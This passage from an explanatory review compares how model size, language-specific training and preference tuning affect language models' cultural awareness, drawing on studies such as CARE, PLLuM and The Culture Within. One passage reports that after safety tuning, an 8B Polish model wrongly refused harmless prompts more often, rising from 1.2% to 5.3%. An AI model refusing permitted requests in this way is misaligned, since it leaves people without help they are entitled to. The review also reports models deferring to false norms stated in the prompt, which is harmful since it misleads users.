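The question format also affects how much size appears to matter. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest open-weight model in the Igbo study by Uzor and colleagues, answered 89.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When it explained the same customs in its own words, the linguist rated 3.4% of its answers fully correct.

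### What happens inside the models

Researchers can sometimes look inside an open-weight model to see whether a wrong answer comes from missing knowledge or from a failure to use it. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) did this with mythological figures from ten cultures, such as each culture's supreme sky god. They trained a simple classifier to identify the culture from a model's internal activations, and compared its accuracy with that of the model's answers.

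| Model | Classifier identifies the culture | Model picks the right name from ten | Model produces the right name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 77% | 42% | 13% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 77% | 70% | 18% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 83% | 83% | 26% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61% | 41% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 73% | 33% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |

As models get larger, they improve dramatically at picking a name but much more slowly at producing one. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to express it. The classifier is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because its input already contains the figure's name, and recognising that a name is Finnish is easier than recalling it, for people as well as models. The second and third columns of percentages are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that multiple-choice tests exaggerate what a larger model will contribute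 to a conversation. However, the test covers names of gods rather than norms, and a polite reply rarely depends on a single word.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, October 2026) studied norms directly, using 9,261 scenarios about 75 countries, again based on the Cultural Atlas. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the host should put it aside to open later. The models either chose between two behaviours or gave open-ended advice, and the researchers varied what the prompt told the models. A false norm here is a statement that contradicts the Atlas, such as "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving."

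| What the prompt gave | Format | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | Choice of two | 75.6% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Country | Free advice | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | Free advice | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | Free advice | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

When the prompt gave only the country, the largest model did best, scoring 16 points higher than the smallest in free-form advice. Stating the norm in the prompt cut that lead to 3 points. The three models come from different families, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, but it is consistent with *NORMCRAFT*'s finding that stating a norm provides much of the benefit of using a larger model.

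When the prompt named no country, the models tended to assume an English-speaking one. Their free-form advice fitted the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut this difference to 7 to 9 points. The models' internal activations showed the same default, since naming the United States changed them less than naming any other country did.

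The tests with false norms show most clearly that a model can know a norm without applying it. Arif and colleagues looked at cases where the model had given the right advice when told only the country. With a false norm in the prompt, Llama still gave the right advice in 25.5% of these cases and Gemma in 17.6%. The researchers then blocked attention, the mechanism that lets later words draw on earlier ones, between the stated norm and everything after the user's message. The figures rose to 88.9% and 85.7%, which shows that the false norm had overridden the correct answer without erasing it.

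Most of this happened in a narrow part of each model. Cutting the connection in four of Llama's 32 layers produced 73% of the full effect, and cutting it in six of Gemma's 48 layers produced 86%. True and false norms took effect at the same depth, so the models seem to take in whatever the prompt states with little comparison to what they have learned about the country.

The models' advice depended more on how the prompt presented the false norm than on anything the researchers found in the models' knowledge. When the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, none of the three models gave the right advice more than 7.5% of the time. When the user added a note of doubt, Llama's figure rose to 43.2%, Gemma's to 59.5% and Qwen's to 91.0%. Qwen's better resistance to a false claim therefore disappears when the claim is attributed to a source, as a claim found on a web page would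 be.

Some of this deference is reasonable. If a user in Jakarta says that everyone in their family opens presents right away, a good reply should accept that, even if the Cultural Atlas describes a different norm. The scenarios instead present the false norm as a fact about people in general, so resisting it is the better response, and models need to distinguish the two cases.

Resisting false norms also doesn't require a large model. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on examples that included corrections of false norms. On new scenarios, the tuned 8B Llama gave the right advice despite a false norm 85.4% of the time, about twice the rate of the 27B Qwen model before tuning (40.8%). Llama became a little worse at following true norms, falling from 93.3% to 86.9%. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may dismiss someone who accurately describes a custom of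 their own community.

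## What training data and tuning contribute apart from size

Despite a false norm, the fine-tuned 8B Llama gave the right advice about twice as often as an untuned model more than three times its size. Training can evidently outweigh size on one narrow skill. It is harder to say whether training also explains the lead of proprietary models, because most studies can't separate the effect of size from other differences. Proprietary models differ from open-weight models in training text and tuning, but their sizes are rarely published, and researchers often compare them with much smaller open-weight models, which are cheap to run.

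Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) point out in *PLLuM* that the makers of Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mixtral publish the weights but typically withhold the instructions they used for tuning. A researcher can therefore know that one of these models has ten times the parameters of another without knowing how their training differed.

### When the larger model does worse

*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.3 70B on four detection tasks, none of which involved dialogue. The models answered 1 or 0 to indicate whether an Arabic sentence contained hate speech or offensive language, or whether a Bengali sentence contained racism or a threat.

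The researchers also trained both models with their own method, CultureManager. It uses GPT-4o to search the web for material about a culture and turn it into about 1,000 labelled examples, then trains a small add-on to the model on those examples. The table shows average F1 scores out of 100.

| Language | Training | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | None added | 31.0 | 65.1 |
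| Arabic | CultureManager | 57.2 | 67.6 |
| Bengali | None added | 48.2 | 33.0 |
| Bengali | CultureManager | 51.5 | 50.7 |

Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that scaling up a model isn't the same as improving its cultural awareness, but the Bengali reversal may have little to do with culture. Only 48 of the 999 sentences in the racism test contain racism, and only 70 of the 999 in the threat test contain a threat. If the F1 score averages over the "yes" and "no" answers, a program that never flagged anything would score 48.5, slightly more than the 8B model. The 70B model may have answered "yes" too often.

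Training cut the 70B model's lead in Arabic from 34 points to 10 and almost eliminated the 8B model's lead in Bengali. About a thousand examples were therefore enough to remove much of the difference between the two sizes, although part of the effect may have come from the models learning when to answer yes.

*Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, December 2025) attributes performance more to tuning quality and data diversity than to model size. Its test consists of 4,530 multiple-choice, true-or-false and short-answer questions in Chinese and Spanish, so it isn't a dialogue test either. The questions use scenes such as weddings and film discussions to present concepts such as *yuan*, a Chinese idea of destined connection that Spanish *destino* doesn't quite capture.

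The researchers inferred their conclusion about tuning and data from the low scores of the Llama models; no experiment varied either one. Two models of the same size by the same maker provide a better clue. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.11 in Chinese and 0.15 in Spanish, while the newer Qwen3-14B scored 0.23 and 0.32. Size can't explain that doubling, but the newer model may mainly have been better at answering in the required format, rather than at understanding culture. The researchers counted missing answers as wrong, and guessing on the true-or-false questions alone would earn about 0.10.

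Differences in a model's scores between languages are also useful evidence, since its size stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched GPT-4o in Chinese (0.40 against 0.41) but fell far behind in Spanish (0.25 against 0.40). GPT-4o scored about the same in both languages, which suggests that the Spanish questions weren't much harder, so DeepSeek-R1's training is the more likely cause of its lower Spanish score.

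### Training on native speakers' preferences

Experiments that change a model's training and leave its size alone are a more direct test. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, a different team, did this with preferences from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese:

1. Native speakers picked culturally specific questions from existing datasets and wrote new ones, partly by searching social media for phrases such as "culture shock". One of the 3,490 questions asks whether it is appropriate in China to call older people by their first names.
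2. Nine models, ranging from 7B models to GPT-4o, answered each question.
3. Native speakers ranked the answers by cultural appropriateness and rated each from 1 to 10. On a sample that additional annotators also rated, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84 to 0.92.
4. The researchers paired the highest-rated answer to each question with the lowest-rated one.
5. They trained smaller models to favour the better answer in each pair.

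Most of the experiments used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) ÷ p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse))])

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer, p₀ is that probability before training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β, which was 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss starts at 0.693 and falls to 0.626 if training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. Because the method makes some answers more likely than others, it should help more with tone and emphasis than with facts the model has never learned.

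The researchers tested the models on 150 new questions per culture. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 against a human reference, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings. The test used only single questions, so it didn't measure how a model adapts during a conversation.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
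| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All 12 scores rose, though several rose by too little to matter. Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start with stronger cultural performance benefit more. Mistral fits that pattern, but Llama started well behind Gemma and Qwen and gained the most in all three languages.

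The researchers also trained several sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B) and Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) on the Chinese preferences. Every size improved, and a quarter of the data was enough to help, especially for the smaller models. The researchers report a 74% improvement from that quarter, but percentage gains look larger when the starting score is low. For example, a rise from 2.0 to 3.5 would be a 75% improvement.

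Some of the benefit comes from preference training in general. The researchers also trained the four models in the table on UltraFeedback, a machine-translated set of general-purpose preferences that GPT-4 originally produced in English. In Chinese, the average gain was 0.08 points with UltraFeedback and 0.48 with the native speakers' preferences. In Arabic, the gains were 0.34 and 0.45, so the general preferences produced about three quarters as much improvement as the native speakers' preferences, although there were about three times as many of them.

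The experiment also doesn't fully separate tuning from size. GPT-4o or one of the 70B-class models probably often wrote the better answer in a pair, since these models did best on the questions. A 7B model that learns to favour such answers is partly learning from larger models.

### More Japanese text or more parameters

The most useful comparison in *CARE* involves the Swallow models, existing open-weight models that other researchers trained further on a large amount of Japanese text and then tuned to follow instructions in Japanese. They come in several sizes, so readers can compare the benefit of Japanese training with that of extra parameters on the same 150 questions.

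| Model | Original | With Japanese training | Gain from Japanese training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | 2.63 | 5.69 | 3.06 |
| Llama 70B | 5.82 | 7.30 | 1.48 |
| *Gain from size* | *3.19* | *1.61* | |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.09 | 6.51 | 1.42 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5.85 | 6.73 | 0.88 |
| *Gain from size* | *0.76* | *0.22* | |

Extra training on Japanese text helped Llama about as much as a ninefold increase in size, and it helped Gemma more than a threefold increase did. Size and Japanese training each add less when the model already has the other. This may be because a larger model has already learned more from the limited Japanese text in its original training.

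Adding the native speakers' preferences raised the Japanese-trained 8B Llama to 6.01, level with the original 70B model. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the 70B Llama is a later release and Swallow changes both the training text and the tuning. But a similar pattern appears in Chinese without any added training. Qwen2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 7.28 on the Chinese questions, compared with 6.69 for Llama 3.3 70B, though Llama led 5.82 to 3.78 on the Japanese questions.

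### Imitating a better-informed assistant

*CultureConverse*, the test in which a language model simulates the user, also tried tuning on whole conversations. GPT-5 mini played the assistant and could see the simulated user's background, the taboos to avoid and the criteria for success, which an assistant normally has to infer. The researchers then fine-tuned two 8B models, Llama 3.1 and SEA-LION v4 (which specialises in Southeast Asian languages), on 27,860 of these dialogues, all with perfect scores. The table shows the average of the models' scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each from 1 to 5.

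| Model | English | Local languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.03 → 3.10 | 2.46 → 2.55 |
| SEA-LION v4 8B | 2.83 → 2.88 | 2.76 → 2.79 |

These gains of 0.03 to 0.09 are small. GPT-5 mini scored 4.28 on the benchmark without seeing the hidden information, and Llama closed only about 5% of the gap to that score. GPT-5 mini was also the judge, and it might favour models trained on its own writing. The researchers call the gains modest and treat them as a proof of feasibility.

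In English, Llama's helpfulness rose by 0.36 but its honesty fell by 0.11, a trade-off that the averages don't show. Honesty may have fallen because the model Llama imitated had information that Llama didn't. An assistant trained on replies that avoid a taboo nobody has mentioned may learn to guess users' backgrounds.

The small gains are therefore weak evidence against tuning in general. Imitation also did poorly in *CARE*, where training Gemma 2 9B to reproduce human reference answers lowered its Japanese score from 5.09 to 3.49. Training on preferences raised the score slightly.

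### A Polish national model

*PLLuM* is a similar but much larger effort. Six Polish research institutions, with funding from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, further trained open-weight Llama and Mistral models on Polish text. They tuned the models on about 38,000 instructions that people had written or adapted, including more than 3,500 dialogues averaging 12 turns. Trained annotators also ranked sets of four answers by correctness and helpfulness, or scored single answers on qualities such as fairness, safety and natural Polish.

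Native speakers then compared models side by side to check how well they handled Polish language and culture, and the results were a factor in choosing which versions to release. They noticed emails in correct Polish that opened and closed with stock English phrases translated literally. An automatic grammar check would probably miss this, but a Polish reader would find it odd.

In a separate test, experts assessed ten essays that each model wrote for the Polish school-leaving exam, a task that requires references to Polish literature. The totals below are sums of the published counts for each type of error.

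| Model | References to Polish culture | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PLLuM 8x7B | 16 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 53 |
| Bielik 11B v2.3 | 3 | 34 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 9 |

PLLuM included four times as many Polish references as the larger Llama model and made fewer than half as many errors. GPT-4 wrote the most correct Polish but didn't mention Polish culture at all, so correct language evidently doesn't guarantee cultural content. Neither does training in the local language, since Bielik is also a Polish model. But ten essays per model is a small sample, and the number of references in an essay is weak evidence of whether a reply suits the person reading it.

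Kocoń and colleagues also report the effect of preference tuning on a model of fixed size. Before tuning, the Llama-based 8B PLLuM model gave harmful answers to 78.6% of the prompts designed to elicit them. After tuning, it did so for 0.8%, while its wrongful refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 5.3%. The drop in harmful answers is far larger than the change preference tuning produced on the cultural questions. A model can apply the same general refusal behaviour to many prompts, whereas a culturally appropriate reply has to differ with each situation.

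### Dividing up the proprietary lead

Keeping a model's weights closed is unlikely by itself to explain the gap in scores. *CARE* groups DeepSeek-v3 with the closed-source models, but its weights are public. It scored 9.16 in Chinese, 8.04 in Arabic and 8.45 in Japanese, compared with 8.73, 8.05 and 8.27 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-v3 has 671 billion parameters, far more than the other open-weight models in that comparison, so its size, its training or both may explain its scores.

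The Japanese scores allow a rough estimate of what each cause could contribute. The original 8B Llama was 5.64 points behind GPT-4o. These are the shares of that gap that each change closed:

| Change to the 8B Llama | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- |
| Native speakers' preferences | 9% |
| Japanese training | 54% |
| Increase to 70B | 57% |
| Increase to 70B and Japanese training | 83% |

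When a study compares a proprietary model with an 8B one, either size or training in the language could therefore explain more than half of the lead. The shares for size and Japanese training add up to more than 83% because the two overlap. The low figure for preferences comes from only one fairly small dataset, and a company with far more feedback might gain much more.

Comparisons with large open-weight models better show what training contributes apart from size. The original 70B Llama scored 2.45 points below GPT-4o, and Japanese training closed 60% of that gap. If the same share applied to the ratings by Xia and colleagues, language training could account for about 0.4 of the 0.7 points by which the proprietary models led the large open-weight ones. That is a guess based on one language and single questions. GPT-4o also graded its own answers, which may have widened the remaining gap.

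The estimate shows which changes would be enough to close much of the gap, but GPT-4o may have gained its lead in another way. To separate the effects of size, training data and tuning, researchers would need to take a small and a large version of the same base model and train each with and without the same added text in the target language. They would then tune each of the four resulting models with and without the same native speakers' preferences, giving eight models. Native speakers would rate these models in multi-turn conversations without knowing which was which.

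This design would also show whether added text helps small models more than large ones, but detecting that takes more data. The quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

margin = 1.96 × s × √(4 ÷ n)

If scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.8, a margin of 0.3 points requires about 110 scenarios per language, more than seven times as many as Xia and colleagues used. Outsiders could run the experiment on open-weight models. For a proprietary model, only the maker could run it, and would have to leave out any hidden instructions or search tools that the public service adds.
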